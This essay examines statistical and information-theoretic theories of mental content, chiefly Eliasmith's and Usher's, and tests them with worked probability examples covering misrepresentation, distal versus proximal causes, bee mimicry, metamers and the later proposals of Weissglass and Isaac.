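Suppose that several lights flash one after another in neighbouring places. People see movement, as they do in the lights around a cinema sign, and H1 responds as well. Under these conditions, the firing depends most strongly on the flashes, so the flashes are the referent. But the content of the firing is still motion at a certain velocity, because the dependence over all conditions determines the content. Since nothing is moving, H1 misrepresents the flashes.

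Eliasmith explains mistaking a cat for a dog in the same way. In general, the person's "dog" vehicle depends most strongly on dogs, but under the present conditions it depends most strongly on the cat. The vehicle therefore represents the cat as having the properties of a dog.

The theory also allows for smaller errors. Someone who has just seen a black dog can say that it was black and not white, but will eventually pick the wrong sample if asked to choose between increasingly similar shades of black. Eliasmith concludes that representations are better or worse, not simply right or wrong. This seems correct for shades and velocities. It is less helpful with the cat, because mistaking a cat for a dog is more than a slight inaccuracy.

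The corollary is hard to apply to a single occasion, because only things that vary can depend on each other statistically, and a single occasion has one stimulus and one response. "The stimulus conditions of that occasion" must therefore cover a range of similar occasions. If the range is very narrow, nothing varies and the mutual information is zero. If it is very wide, the corollary gives the same answer as the main hypothesis, and the error disappears. For H1, a sensible middle course is to keep using flashes but vary their timing and position. More generally, Eliasmith suggests that the conditions change whenever a physical variable relating the referent to the vehicle changes, such as distance or illumination. But he admits that this makes it hard to separate changes in the conditions from changes in the referent.

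Eliasmith also considers the disjunction problem. One might object that the "dog" vehicle depends most strongly on dogs-or-this-cat. He replies that, over all conditions, this cat has a stronger connection with the person's "cat" vehicle. One could then suggest that the "dog" vehicle depends most strongly on dogs-or-this-cat-under-these-conditions. He answers that this would be self-contradictory, because one can't measure a dependence under all conditions on something restricted to a few of them.

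The second reply is not convincing. "A dog, or this cat at dusk" is either present or absent on every occasion, whatever the light, so one can calculate how strongly the vehicle depends on it. H1 raises a similar problem. *Apparent* velocity could be defined as real velocity when something moves, and as the distance between flashes divided by the time between them when nothing does. This quantity exists under all the conditions in the example. If H1 responds to flashes much as it does to motion, its firing will depend more strongly on apparent velocity than on real velocity, so H1 will make no mistake about the flashes. Eliasmith acknowledges in a footnote that someone may ask what justifies separating velocities from nearby flashes, and he refers readers to his thesis. One could exclude apparent velocity by allowing only the quantities that physics uses, but this would restrict the list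 of candidates, like Rupert's restriction to natural kinds.

### Does the animal have the joint distribution?

Someone has to observe both velocities and spikes to fill in the table, but a fly has only the spikes. This kind of gap is central to the neuroscientist Romain Brette's criticism of the idea that neurons encode the world. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), he argues that neural codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. On his blog, he compares the situation to that of someone a few centuries ago who receives a papyrus covered in hieroglyphs. They can learn very little from it until they have the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in Greek, and even then they need to understand Greek.

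Brette (2019), replying to his commentators in *Neural coding*, gives a more specific version of the problem. Many sensory neurons adapt, firing less and less when a stimulus stays the same, so a velocity that earlier produced four spikes may later produce three. An experimenter can allow for this by measuring how the relation between velocity and spikes has changed, but an animal that decodes its own neurons would have to change its decoding in exactly the right way without independent access to the stimulus.

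Eliasmith offers a partial answer. He accepts that an animal needs a statistical model of how its responses relate to its environment, and he thinks that animals are born with a rough one, which experience improves. As evidence, he cites research suggesting that infants perceive the unity of objects at three months, and object-recognition programs that have solved difficult problems by starting with a very general model of this sort. This makes it plausible that a crude model is useful, but it doesn't explain how the model comes to fit the animal's own neurons, or how it continues to fit them as they adapt.

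Natural selection could produce some of the fit, since a fly that turned the wrong way whenever H1 fired would probably leave few descendants. Action could produce more, because a fly that turns also changes the motion it sees. Brette holds that perceptual systems have to build information from the relations between sensory signals and actions. But he sees this as an alternative to neural codes, which he thinks have too little structure to represent such relations.

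Some of Brette's commentators defend more cautious ideas of coding. De Wit and colleagues agree that researchers too often ask what an experimenter can decode, and propose asking instead what the brain might be able to decode. Brette replies that an experimenter literally turns spikes back into a velocity, whereas a brain only turns neural activity into more neural activity, so for the brain "decoding" remains a metaphor. Gallistel thinks that in colour vision the brain captures much of the information available from surfaces. Brette concedes that the first steps of perception can be described as communication, because they turn a physical quantity such as light into a biological signal, but he doubts that this description fits categories such as "tree", which may be constructions of the mind. H1 is only a few steps from the fly's light-sensitive cells, so it is a much easier case for Eliasmith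 than a person's "dog" vehicle.

Another, more direct reply is to separate the hypothesis from the argument that led to it. The statistical dependence hypothesis concerns what a vehicle in fact depends on, which the animal doesn't need to know. H1's firing can depend on velocity even if nothing in the fly calculates a probability. I think this protects the hypothesis from Brette's objection. But it also makes the animal's perspective less important than Eliasmith suggests. Mutual information has the same value in both directions, so an observer who measured forward probabilities and used the right stimulus distribution would reach the same conclusion about the referent.

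### Average and pointwise information

Eliasmith measures statistical dependence by mutual information and notes that Usher does something similar. In a footnote, Eliasmith gives formulas for both the average over two variables and the pointwise value, which is for a pair of single events. His hypothesis is most naturally read as using the average, since it concerns all of a vehicle's responses under all conditions. Usher's rule uses the pointwise value. The two measures give different results in the invented example of a wood with 100 dogs, 300 cats and 600 foxes. Neither philosopher does this calculation, but the example's figures are enough to do it. For each animal, the average covers the four combinations of the animal being present or absent and DOG firing or not firing.

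| Animal | Pointwise information when DOG fires | Average information between DOG's activity and the animal's presence |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.96 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Cat | −2.04 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Fox | 0.29 bits | 0.04 bits |

By the average measure, DOG's activity depends most strongly on *cats*. DOG is silent in 590 of the 1,000 encounters, 270 of them with a cat. The probability of a cat is 30% overall, 46% when DOG is silent and only 7% when it fires. DOG's silence is therefore fairly good evidence of a cat, and its firing is very good evidence that there is no cat. Both contribute to average mutual information, which measures how closely two things are related, regardless of whether one makes the other more or less likely.

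For the same reason, the measure can't distinguish the presence of a cat from its absence. In this wood, an animal that is not a cat must be a dog or a fox, so DOG's activity also shares 0.14 bits with the presence of a dog-or-fox. This is almost three times the figure for dogs, so average mutual information, unlike Usher's rule, can favour a disjunction.

Eliasmith's reply about the "cat" vehicle suggests a partial repair. The mutual information between CAT's activity and the presence of cats is about 0.25 bits, compared with 0.14 for DOG's activity. If we assign each animal to the state that depends on it most, cats are assigned to CAT and dogs to DOG. But CAT's activity also has 0.25 bits of mutual information with the presence of a dog-or-fox, so we still need something like the pointwise values to establish that CAT represents cats rather than dogs-or-foxes.

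The problem is less serious for graded variables such as position and velocity, which Eliasmith usually has in mind. He asks which variable H1's firing depends on and then uses the firing to estimate that variable's value, rather than asking whether H1 represents a velocity of 1 or a velocity of 2. One could treat the wood the same way, with "kind of animal" as a single variable with three values. DOG's activity shares 0.16 bits with this variable, more than with the presence or absence of any one animal. But someone who inferred the stimulus from DOG's firing would guess "fox", whereas by Usher's rule DOG represents dogs.

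Adding detail to a variable can never lower its average mutual information with a response, so H1's firing must share at least as much information with velocity and brightness together as with velocity alone. Average mutual information thus favours detailed variables, much as Usher's rule favours narrow classes.

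## Why the strongest dependence is often with a nearby cause

A face affects the brain through a chain of causes. Light from the face reaches the retina, activity in the retina affects the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), and activity in the thalamus eventually affects the fusiform face area, a part of the cortex that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. The face is a *distal* cause of activity in the fusiform face area because several steps separate the two. The light on the retina and the activity in the thalamus are more *proximal* causes.

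Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories like Usher's and Eliasmith's identify the wrong cause in this chain as what neurons represent. If some neurons in the face area depend strongly on faces, they will normally depend even more strongly on the neurons in the thalamus through which faces affect them. The theories would then imply that the face-area neurons represent activity in the thalamus, which is very hard to believe. Even if one could exclude other parts of the brain from what these neurons can represent, they would still seem to represent face-looking things rather than faces, since a good mask may activate them too. People recognise face-looking things by certain features, so the neurons should depend even more strongly on those features, and so on down to the last cause before the neurons fire.

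### Why the nearer cause does at least as well

Artiga and Sebastián argue this in words, but it also follows from the probabilities. Let S be the distal cause, R the brain state and X everything through which S affects R, such as the whole pattern of light on the retina. (In an artificial network that receives photographs, the pixels would take the place of the light.) Once X is fixed, S makes no further difference to R. The forward probability of R given S is then an average over the possible inputs:

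P(R|S) = Σ P(R|X) × P(X|S)

So some input is at least as likely as S to set off R, as with the narrow classes of dog under Usher's rule.

Suppose a person glances at 1,000 things, 200 of which are faces. Something face-like appears on the retina for 180 of the faces and for 40 of the other things. A brain state occurs in 80% of the cases where something face-like appears on the retina and in 5% of the rest.

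| Candidate | Forward probability | Pointwise mutual information | Average mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.725 | 1.75 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Face-like appearance | 0.80 | 1.90 bits | 0.37 bits |

The appearance does better on every measure. Twenty of the faces don't look like faces from where the person is standing, and these rarely set off the state.

For average mutual information, the general result is the *data processing inequality*. It follows from this equation, which holds whenever S affects R only through X:

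I(X;R) = I(S;R) + I(X;R|S)

The last term is the information that the input and the state still share once we know whether S is present. It is about 0.13 bits in the example, and it can never be negative, so I(X;R) is at least as high as I(S;R). The two are equal only if, once we know whether a face is present, the other details of the input make no difference to how the state responds. This is unlikely for a real neuron, which will respond more readily to a face in good light than to one in shadow.

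Usher's condition 2, which compares states, has the same problem. P(S|R) is likewise an average of P(S|X), so some pattern of activity in the thalamus indicates a face at least as reliably as the state in the face area does. If that pattern counts as a competing state, the state in the face area can't meet condition 2 for faces. Usher could avoid this by comparing only states at the same stage of processing, but he would need a way to identify the stages.

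The derivation requires X to include every route from S to R. Sebastián and Artiga overlook this in one of their examples in *Information and Metacognition*. When a red object moves past, one part of the visual system responds to its colour and another to its motion, and a later state combines the two. They claim the motion state makes the combined state at least as probable as a red moving object does, because the object acts through the motion state. But the object also acts through the colour state. Suppose 10 of every 100 moving objects are red and the visual system makes no mistakes. The combined state then follows 10 of every 100 motion states, a forward probability of 0.1, but it follows every red moving object, a forward probability of 1. The colour and motion states must occur together to make the combined state as probable as the distal cause does.

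Sebastián and Artiga use a second route in another example. Suppose a person has one state that represents red things and another that represents the first state, so the person can think "I am seeing red". Something that often accompanies red things may also set off the second state, even when the person fails to see the red. Red things could then set off the second state more reliably than the first state does, and by Usher's rule the second state would represent red things. The nearest cause is therefore not always the strongest candidate, but the exceptions can depend on which things happen to occur together in a particular environment.

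### Eliasmith's three conditions

Eliasmith noticed the difficulty in his thesis. He writes that the statistical dependence hypothesis, as it stands, leads to a kind of solipsism, because a vehicle probably depends most strongly on another vehicle that feeds into it. He therefore requires a referent to meet three conditions:

1. It has the highest statistical dependence with the vehicle.
2. It transfers energy to the vehicle or receives energy from it.
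3. No computational description accounts for the dependence.

The energy condition comes from the philosopher David Fair, who holds that to cause something is to transfer energy to it. For example, petrol in a tank might move a float, which moves a lever, which moves the needle of a gauge. The condition excludes coincidences. In Eliasmith's example, the clock on the Peace Tower strikes 12 when he goes to lunch in Montreal, but neither event causes the other.

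It also deals with the case of two people looking at the same cat. Each person's brain state might depend more strongly on the other person's than on the cat. No energy passes between the two brain states, so neither can be the referent of the other, and both people represent the cat.

This problem arises only when something besides the cat affects both people. If the cat is the only thing that affects them both, the data processing inequality applies here too, so neither person's brain state can share more information with the other's than with the cat. But poor light, for example, could make them both mistake a fox for a cat. Their brain states would then match each other but not the animal in front of them, and the energy condition would be needed to exclude the other person's brain.

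The condition no longer helps if the two people talk. Eliasmith says that someone who hears a description of a moon rock receives energy from the rock through the speaker. By that standard, a person who says "cat" transfers energy from her brain to her friend's, so her brain state becomes a candidate for what his state refers to.

Eliasmith intends the computation condition to exclude causes like activity in the thalamus. He uses "computational description" to mean an account of how neurons encode the signals they receive and how other neurons decode or transform them. He explains the condition with three cases, and the derivation makes a difference in each.

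The first is a *motor emulator*, a brain circuit that predicts the results of a movement. When someone reaches for a pen, the command to the arm also goes to the emulator, which predicts the signals that the arm will send back about its position. The prediction is ready before those signals arrive, so the brain can use it to slow the arm down in time. According to Eliasmith, the emulator's activity depends most strongly on the returning signals. He can't exclude them as the referent for coming later, because he wants vehicles to be able to represent things they cause. But the signals are neural, and their relation to the emulator falls under the computational description, so the condition excludes them and the referent is the position of the arm.

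The condition may not be necessary here. The command affects the returning signals by moving the arm. If nothing else connects the emulator with those signals, the emulator's activity shares at least as much information with the arm's position as with the signals. The arm's position would then be at least as good a candidate as the signals, even without the condition.

Eliasmith's second case concerns neurons that hold the eye's horizontal position. They receive a command about the eye's velocity, add it up over time to get a position, and send the result to the eye muscles. Their activity is strongly related to both the velocity command and the eye's actual position. The condition excludes the command because adding it up is a computation within the nervous system, so the neurons represent the eye's position.

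But the condition does not exclude the contraction of the eye muscles, which also takes place outside the nervous system. The neurons move the eye only by making these muscles contract, so they share at least as much information with the contraction as with the position of the eye. The same problem therefore arises for nearby effects as for nearby causes.

In the third case, a person watches a live scan of their own brain and thinks about one of the neural states it shows. Eliasmith wants the thought to refer to that state, even though the state is inside the nervous system, so his condition excludes a cause only if a computational description accounts for the dependence. Here, the dependence runs through the scanner and screen, which no description of the person's neural computation covers.

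Eliasmith simply supposes that the thought depends most strongly on the neural state. But if the neural state affects the thought only through the picture on the screen, the thought depends at least as strongly on the picture as on the neural state. The picture is outside the nervous system and transfers energy to the thought, so it meets the other two conditions. His theory therefore implies that the person is thinking about the picture, unless the two dependences are equally strong.

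In *Neurosemantics and categories*, Eliasmith calls the threat of solipsism a rather artificial problem, because a theory of representation is about the relation between a system and what it represents. He therefore applies the hypothesis only to things outside the system, which he takes to be the nervous system. This is simpler, but it seems to exclude the neural state on the scan too.

### Does the computation condition exclude the right things?

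Artiga and Sebastián object that the condition may be circular. Many philosophers think that computation consists in operations on representations. If so, finding out whether two brain states are computationally related requires knowing whether they are representations and what they represent, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Eliasmith may be able to avoid this problem, because he says that neurons are well understood as physical units, whatever their activity means. The condition could therefore exclude a cause whenever the dependence runs entirely through neurons, which an anatomist could check without knowing what any neuron represents. This version of the condition would exclude the thalamus as a referent for the face area and the velocity command as a referent for the eye-position neurons, but not the state on the brain scan.

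This version would also avoid a problem with the word "computational". Eliasmith also describes the relation between neurons and the world in terms of encoding and decoding. Cells in the retina encode light, and the eye muscles help decode neural activity into an eye position. If encoding and decoding were enough for a computational description, the condition would exclude light and eye positions as well. The relevant difference between the thalamus and the face is that the thalamus is part of the nervous system.

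However, a purely anatomical condition needs a justification, and Sebastián and Artiga call Eliasmith's version ad hoc. Eliasmith could reply that he only set out to explain how neurons represent the external world. That is a reasonable limit on a theory's subject, but it excludes the thalamus from the comparison in advance, so the theory doesn't explain why the face area represents faces rather than representing the thalamus.

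The condition also seems to exclude too much. Artiga and Sebastián point out that some brain states represent other states of the brain or the body. The objection is weaker for the body, since Eliasmith's own examples include neurons that represent the positions of the arm and the eye. It is stronger for the brain, because on higher-order theories of consciousness, a person sees red consciously only if one brain state represents another brain state that represents red. Artiga and Sebastián don't claim that these theories are true, but they think a definition of representation shouldn't rule them out. The anatomical version has the same fault, because if the two states are connected by neurons alone, neither can represent the other, whatever experiments show about how the brain uses them.

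Finally, the condition excludes too little, because photons and face-looking things are outside the nervous system. Eliasmith can't just exclude photons as well, because he needs them as referents elsewhere. In his account of how a person sees a dog in a field, the cones of the retina represent the rate at which photons strike them. A map in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps to direct the eyes, represents average rates over larger areas. He says that referents begin to be things in the outside world in the primary visual cortex, and that neurons much further along may represent the dog itself.

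He draws the line at the visual cortex because some cells there respond to the orientation of an edge and are little affected by how bright the light is, so the rate at which photons arrive is a poor candidate for what these cells represent. This is a good argument against simple measures of brightness, but the edge affects the cells only through the differences in light between neighbouring points on the retina. The cells depend at least as strongly on that pattern of differences as on the edge.

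### The photon objection

Eliasmith raises a similar objection to his own theory when he asks why the "dog" vehicle represents the dog in the field and not the photons between the dog and the eye. He first replies that the vehicle hardly depends on any particular photon, because the retina absorbs each photon almost at once while the neurons go on firing. This is true, but the derivation is about the whole pattern of light, which doesn't depend on any particular photon either.

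He then considers a better candidate, the set of all photons that have ever bounced off the dog, just before they reach the retina. He grants that the vehicle might depend as strongly on this set as on the dog, but gives three reasons for choosing the dog.

His first reason is simplicity. The set of photons is hard to specify, and what its members have in common is that they bounced off the dog. This would settle a tie between the dog and the light, but they tie only if the dog's appearance makes no difference to the vehicle. Otherwise the vehicle depends more on the light, and simplicity would have to outweigh that difference in dependence, such as the 0.13 bits in the example of the faces. The hypothesis doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

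Light with a dog-like pattern, whatever it bounced off, is a stronger rival candidate than the set of photons, because the vehicle would respond in the same way if light with that pattern came from a fox or a stuffed dog. The photons in this class didn't all bounce off a dog, and "dog-like pattern of light" is not much harder to specify than "dog".

Eliasmith's second reason is that dogs affect several senses. They are furry, noisy and smelly, so the "dog" vehicle depends only partly on light. This is a better reply, because each sense gives the dog another way to affect the vehicle.

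For example, suppose a dog is nearby on 200 of 1,000 occasions. There are three signs of a dog: a dog-like look, a bark and a smell. Each is present on 80% of the occasions with a dog and on 10% of the others, and the signs are independent of each other given whether a dog is nearby. The vehicle fires whenever at least two of them are present.

| Candidate | Forward probability | Average mutual information |
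|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.48 bits |
| Dog-like look | 0.70 | 0.32 bits |
| At least two of the three signs | 1.00 | 0.73 bits |

The dependence is much stronger with the dog than with the dog-like look, the bark or the smell, which all have the same figure. It is stronger still with the combination of signs, as the derivation requires. Eliasmith expects someone to propose a combination like this and replies that the dog is the source of all its parts. This is the argument from simplicity again, but it is more convincing here. "Dog-like light" may be a reasonably natural class, but no science would need the class "any two of a certain look, sound and smell", except to describe how animals recognise dogs.

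He adds that even when a person only sees the dog, the vehicle also includes the sound and smell that the brain infers. But in that case the brain infers them from the light, so including them can't make the vehicle depend more strongly on the dog than on the light.

The third reason is that the person uses the "dog" vehicle to ascribe properties such as being vicious, and a set of photons can't be vicious. Eliasmith admits that this reduces to the earlier argument, because someone who took the vehicle to refer to photons would also describe the ascribed property differently. The third reason also doesn't rule out everything else that looks like a dog, since a wolf that does can be vicious too.

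The reply that appeals to several senses therefore still works, as long as the list of candidates excludes artificial combinations. Simplicity can help justify excluding them, but it can't outweigh a real difference in dependence by itself. How the representation is used doesn't yet give us an independent reason to choose the dog as its content.

Even the surviving reply doesn't help with vehicles that receive their input through one sense. If the neurons in the face area respond only to what a person sees, then faces have no second route to those neurons that could make the dependence on faces stronger than the dependence on face-like appearances. One could try to exclude the appearances by allowing states to represent only natural kinds, as Rupert does. But Artiga and Sebastián point out that his definition of natural kinds is very liberal and probably includes photons and some kinds of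 neural state. A stricter definition that excluded these would prevent anything from representing them, including the cones that Eliasmith takes to represent photons. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a state's biological function might select the distal cause instead, but add that it would then be unclear what the strongest dependence contributes.

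## Frequent error, ambiguous states and duplicate states

Droneflies are harmless insects that look and fly like honeybees, so predators that avoid bees often avoid droneflies too. Artiga and Sebastián use this mimicry to argue that Usher's rule can't account for some states that are wrong more often than they are right. Suppose a predator has a brain state, R, that makes it leave an insect alone. Bees and droneflies each set off R with a probability of 0.6, but 60% of the insects are droneflies and 40% are bees. If R represents bees, as Artiga and Sebastián think it does, then 60% of its occurrences are mistakes.

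If the predator met no other insects, R would occur 60% of the time whichever kind it met, so R would carry no information about which kind it had met. The next table therefore adds 1,000 other insects, which rarely set off R. The last column gives the average mutual information between R's activity and the presence of each kind of insect.

| Insect | Encounters | Times R occurs | Forward probability | Backward probability | Pointwise information | Average information |
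|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.88 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Dronefly | 600 | 360 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.88 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Bee or dronefly | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.88 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Other | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −2.70 bits | 0.28 bits |

Condition 1 of Usher's rule requires a class to have a strictly higher forward probability than every other class. Bees, droneflies and the combined class all tie at 0.6, so R represents none of them. The tie causes this result, not the number of mistakes. If bees set off R with a probability of 0.61, bees would meet condition 1 even if there were a hundred droneflies for every bee.

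Artiga and Sebastián also describe how droneflies could come to set off R more reliably than bees do. When mimics become common, a predator may do better to risk attacking anything that looks like a bee. Looking like a bee then protects bees less, so they might evolve to look different. Condition 1 would then imply that R represents droneflies. This scenario is based on what natural selection could do, without measurements from any predator's brain. But Artiga and Sebastián suggest that even the possibility of a predator that represents bees and usually mistakes droneflies for them may be enough to be a problem for the theory.

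### Would killing bees change what the state represents?

Under condition 1, a state can produce more false alarms than correct ones only if what it represents is rarer than the things that trigger it by mistake. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that the theory implausibly makes representation depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's mental state represents.

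This doesn't follow for condition 1, which uses only forward probabilities. If 300 of the 400 bees died, more of the predator's alarms would be false, but under condition 1 the alarms would still represent the same thing.

Condition 2 is more complicated, because it compares backward probabilities, which do depend on how many bees there are. Bayes' rule shows how, if we write it in terms of odds:

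P(bee|R) / P(not bee|R) = [P(bee) / P(not bee)] × [P(R|bee) / P(R|not bee)]

The first factor on the right is the same for every state, so it can't change which state indicates a bee most reliably. Killing bees therefore doesn't affect whether R meets condition 2 for bees. But P(R|not bee) is an average over all the other insects, so the number of droneflies can affect whether R meets it.

For example, suppose a predator has two states, BEE and WASP, and sometimes reacts with neither. A bee sets off BEE with a probability of 0.7, a dronefly with 0.6 and a wasp with 0.1. The probabilities for WASP are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.8. BEE meets condition 1 for bees, but whether it meets condition 2 depends on the population:

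| Population | Share of BEE's occurrences with a bee | Share of WASP's occurrences with a bee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bees, 800 droneflies, 100 wasps | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| The same, after half the bees die | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| The same, after half the droneflies die instead | 21.9% | 16.7% |

With 800 droneflies, BEE fails condition 2 and represents nothing. Killing bees doesn't change this, but killing half of the droneflies gives BEE a referent. Artiga and Sebastián are therefore right that Usher's full rule is sensitive to base rates (how common each thing is), although their example should have reduced the number of droneflies rather than bees. Killing bees could still affect which state represents wasps, just as the loss of dogs from the wood meant that no state represented foxes.

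Their objection works best against average mutual information, which contains P(S) directly. In the mimicry table, the average measure is higher for droneflies (0.10 bits) than for bees (0.06 bits), only because there are more droneflies. If half the droneflies died, it would be higher for bees (0.11 bits) than for droneflies (0.07 bits).

### Eliasmith's answer to Millikan

In his thesis, Eliasmith answers Millikan's objection about frequent false alarms much as Usher does. His example is a bird that sorts everything into cats and non-cats, and he proves a general result about it in an appendix. Let x be the probability of the bird's "cat" state given a cat, and y the probability of that state given a non-cat. Measured by the ratio whose logarithm is pointwise mutual information, the state depends more strongly on cats than on non-cats if and only if x is greater than y, however rare cats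 are.

Suppose x is 0.95, y is 0.6 and one encounter in a hundred is with a cat. Out of 10,000 encounters, 95 of the bird's alarms are correct and 5,940 are false. The bird even mistakes non-cats for cats more often than not. But a cat still makes the state about 1.6 times as likely as average, while a non-cat makes it slightly less likely.

This answers Millikan's worry about frequency, but the proof compares only two classes, a thing and everything else. For the predator in the mimicry table, R has a probability of 0.6 given a bee and 0.26 given anything else, so it depends more strongly on bees than on non-bees. R also has a probability of 0.6 given a dronefly and 0.21 given anything else, so it depends more strongly on droneflies than on non-droneflies. The proof therefore gives no reason to choose between bees and droneflies.

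Eliasmith has another answer for this case, because he doesn't think a theory should exclude every disjunction. He imagines a person who can't tell dogs from cats and calls them all dogs. The person's "dog" vehicle depends on both animals in the same way under all conditions, so calling a cat a dog is not a mistake by the person's own standard, though it is by a *social* standard, because other people can tell the difference. He also describes an *absolute* standard, which refers to possible observers. Before anyone understood chemistry, people would have called a liquid that merely looked like water "water", and they would have been wrong only by this standard, because later chemists could tell the two apart.

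If the predator can't distinguish bees from droneflies by any means, then by its own standard R represents both, and avoiding a dronefly is not an error. Only an observer who can tell them apart would call that an error. Eliasmith adds that "bee or dronefly" is a disjunction only in a language that has separate words for the two insects. This seems reasonable, but then whether the predator is usually wrong depends on whose distinctions we use.

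Rupert suggests that if a female animal's state for choosing a mate correlates better with males of another species than with males of her own, it may represent those other males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that her behaviour and the existence of the state would then be very hard to explain. They similarly ask why a predator whose brain state meant "dronefly" would leave the insect alone, since droneflies are harmless food.

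That is a good objection to the view that R represents only droneflies, but a weaker one to the view that R represents both insects. If a meal is worth one unit to the predator and a sting loses it five, then attacking an insect that could be either one gains 0.6 units on average and loses 2. The predator therefore does better to avoid them all, and we need not suppose that it takes every one of them for a bee. But this explanation relies on the fact that bees sting, which is not part of the probabilities of R given each insect.

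Artiga and Sebastián also consider the reply that R represents whatever bees and droneflies have in common, such as looking like a bee. They think this might be plausible for simple animals but not for people, who can obviously think about bees, even if most of the insects they call bees are droneflies. However, people can also examine an insect closely or ask an entomologist. Even if they rarely do, bees will set off their "bee" state slightly more reliably than droneflies do. That is all condition 1 requires, so people can make errors very often without producing a tie between bees and droneflies.

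### One state with two causes, two states with one cause

Usher's rule pairs states and classes one to one. Artiga and Sebastián argue that real representations often don't pair off this way.

Their example of a state with two causes comes from colour vision. The human eye has three types of cone cell, and each adds up the light it receives over a broad range of wavelengths. Two surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths can therefore produce the same response. Such colours are called *metamers*. If a state in the visual cortex responds to two metamers, C₁ and C₂, it seems natural to think that it represents both. But if C₁ sets it off even slightly more reliably, perhaps because the two surfaces match in daylight but not under a lamp, condition 1 implies that the state represents C₁ alone. The animal then can't represent C₂, even if C₂ is the second most common colour around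 it. If the two are exactly tied, the state represents neither.

Adding "C₁ or C₂" to the list of candidates doesn't help, because the averaging that stops a "dog" state from representing dogs-or-foxes also rules out disjunctions that a theory should allow.

Condition 2 causes the opposite problem when two states represent the same thing. Suppose one state in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both track the path of a moving object. If the object is on a certain path 95% of the time when the visual state occurs and 90% of the time when the auditory state occurs, the auditory state fails condition 2 and so does not represent the path. If the person's eyesight then got worse and the 95% fell to 85%, the auditory state would start to represent the path and the visual state would stop, although the person's hearing had not changed.

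Artiga and Sebastián point out that psychologists take this kind of duplication seriously. According to the *intersensory redundancy hypothesis*, infants learn more easily when two senses give them the same information. For example, an infant should find it easier to follow an object behind a screen if the object's sound and appearance indicate the same path. Experiments should decide whether the hypothesis is true, so a theory of content should not rule it out by definition.

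The objection is serious for Usher but doesn't affect every statistical theory. Rupert's theory has no counterpart to condition 2, and Eliasmith's hypothesis allows two vehicles to depend most strongly on the same thing. Usher could apply condition 2 only to states within the same sense, but many neurons within one sense have nearly the same preferences, and it would be odd if only the most reliable of them represented anything. The same question arises for duplicate features in artificial networks.

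Rupert's provision for near ties would solve the problem of metamers. Artiga and Sebastián consider a similar change to Usher's rule, replacing "greater than" with "at least as great as" in both conditions. Their version helps only with exact ties, so Rupert's is more useful. But Artiga and Sebastián raise two objections that apply to both versions. One is that an ambiguous state may respond much more reliably to one of the things it represents than to the other.

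The other objection seems harder to avoid. If C₁ and C₂ were as common as the bees and droneflies in the table, and set off the colour state with the same probabilities, every number in the table would be the same for both cases. No rule that uses only these numbers could then give different answers for the two cases. But Artiga and Sebastián want the colour state to represent both of its causes and the predator's state to represent only bees. Someone who relies on near ties must therefore either accept that the predator's state is ambiguous, as Eliasmith does for a creature that can't tell two things apart, or appeal to some further difference between the cases, such as what happens to a predator that attacks a bee.

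### Weissglass: the greatest reduction in surprise

Several philosophers have since proposed other ways to get from probabilities to content. Weissglass defines the content of a signal as the event whose *surprisal* the signal reduces most. The surprisal of an event is −log₂ P(event), which is higher for less probable events. In the mimicry table, a bee has a probability of 20%, so its surprisal is 2.32 bits. Given R, its probability rises to 37% and its surprisal falls to 1.44 bits, a reduction of 0.88 bits.

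Weissglass describes this as choosing the event whose probability increases by the largest proportion. If the probability before the signal is how often the event occurs, the reduction in surprisal equals the pointwise mutual information, and the theory ranks events in the same order as Usher's condition 1.

It also treats error in much the same way. A signal is wrong when it occurs without the event it represents. This can happen most of the time, because the event whose probability increases by the largest proportion may still be improbable. For Eliasmith's bird, the "cat" state raises the probability of a cat only from 1% to about 1.6%, but it reduces the surprisal of a cat and slightly increases that of a non-cat.

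The theory compares events for one signal rather than signals with each other, so two signals can represent the same event, which is an advantage over Usher's full rule. But R reduces the surprisal of a bee, a dronefly and a bee-or-dronefly by the same amount, so surprisal can't settle the mimicry case. If we treat a tie as ambiguity, the predator makes no mistake about droneflies, and if we treat it as a failure to represent, the states produced by metamers don't represent anything either. Weissglass also leaves open the partition problem of how to divide the world into events, which is the same as the earlier problem of the list of candidates.

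### Isaac: error when the probabilities change

Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, takes the content of a signal to be the whole list of changes it makes to the probabilities of events, rather than a single event. The list has a pointwise value for each event. Smoke has high values for fire, danger and poor visibility, and might have a negative value for a thunderstorm. R's list would contain 0.88 bits for a bee, 0.88 for a dronefly and −2.70 for another insect. This view can handle metamers, because both colours can have high values, and duplicate states, because their lists are similar. Isaac uses the distance between two lists to measure how close two signals are in meaning.

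Isaac supports his view with work by Bullinaria and Levy, who tested many ways of representing a word by the other words that occur near it. The best representation for tasks such as finding synonyms was a list of pointwise values with every negative value replaced by zero, while the unaltered list did worst. Isaac blames this on a shortage of text, which makes it hard to estimate how rarely two words occur together. He may be right, but the experiments still support a modified version of his theory rather than the theory itself.

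The full list makes it harder to explain error. Smoke from damp grass is not false on this view, even if there is no fire, because smoke makes fire more probable. *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, to lure its males and eat them. Brian Skyrms called this misinformation, but Isaac says the signal is not false either, because it makes both a nearby *Photinus* female and a nearby predator more probable, and both changes match the real correlations. By the same reasoning, R is not in error when it occurs for a dronefly.

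For Isaac, a real error requires a mismatch between the probabilities that determine a signal's content and the probabilities that hold when the signal occurs. Shannon's theory assumes that a source is *ergodic*, which means here that its probabilities are stable and that long-run frequencies reflect them. If the probabilities change, a signal may keep the content that matched the old ones.

For example, suppose the droneflies have only just arrived. Before they arrived, the predator met 400 bees and 1,000 other insects. A bee was present in 83% of R's occurrences and 29% of all encounters, so R carried 1.53 bits in favour of a bee. With the droneflies, it carries only 0.88 bits. If the old probabilities still determine R's content, then R now represents too large an increase in the probability of a bee.

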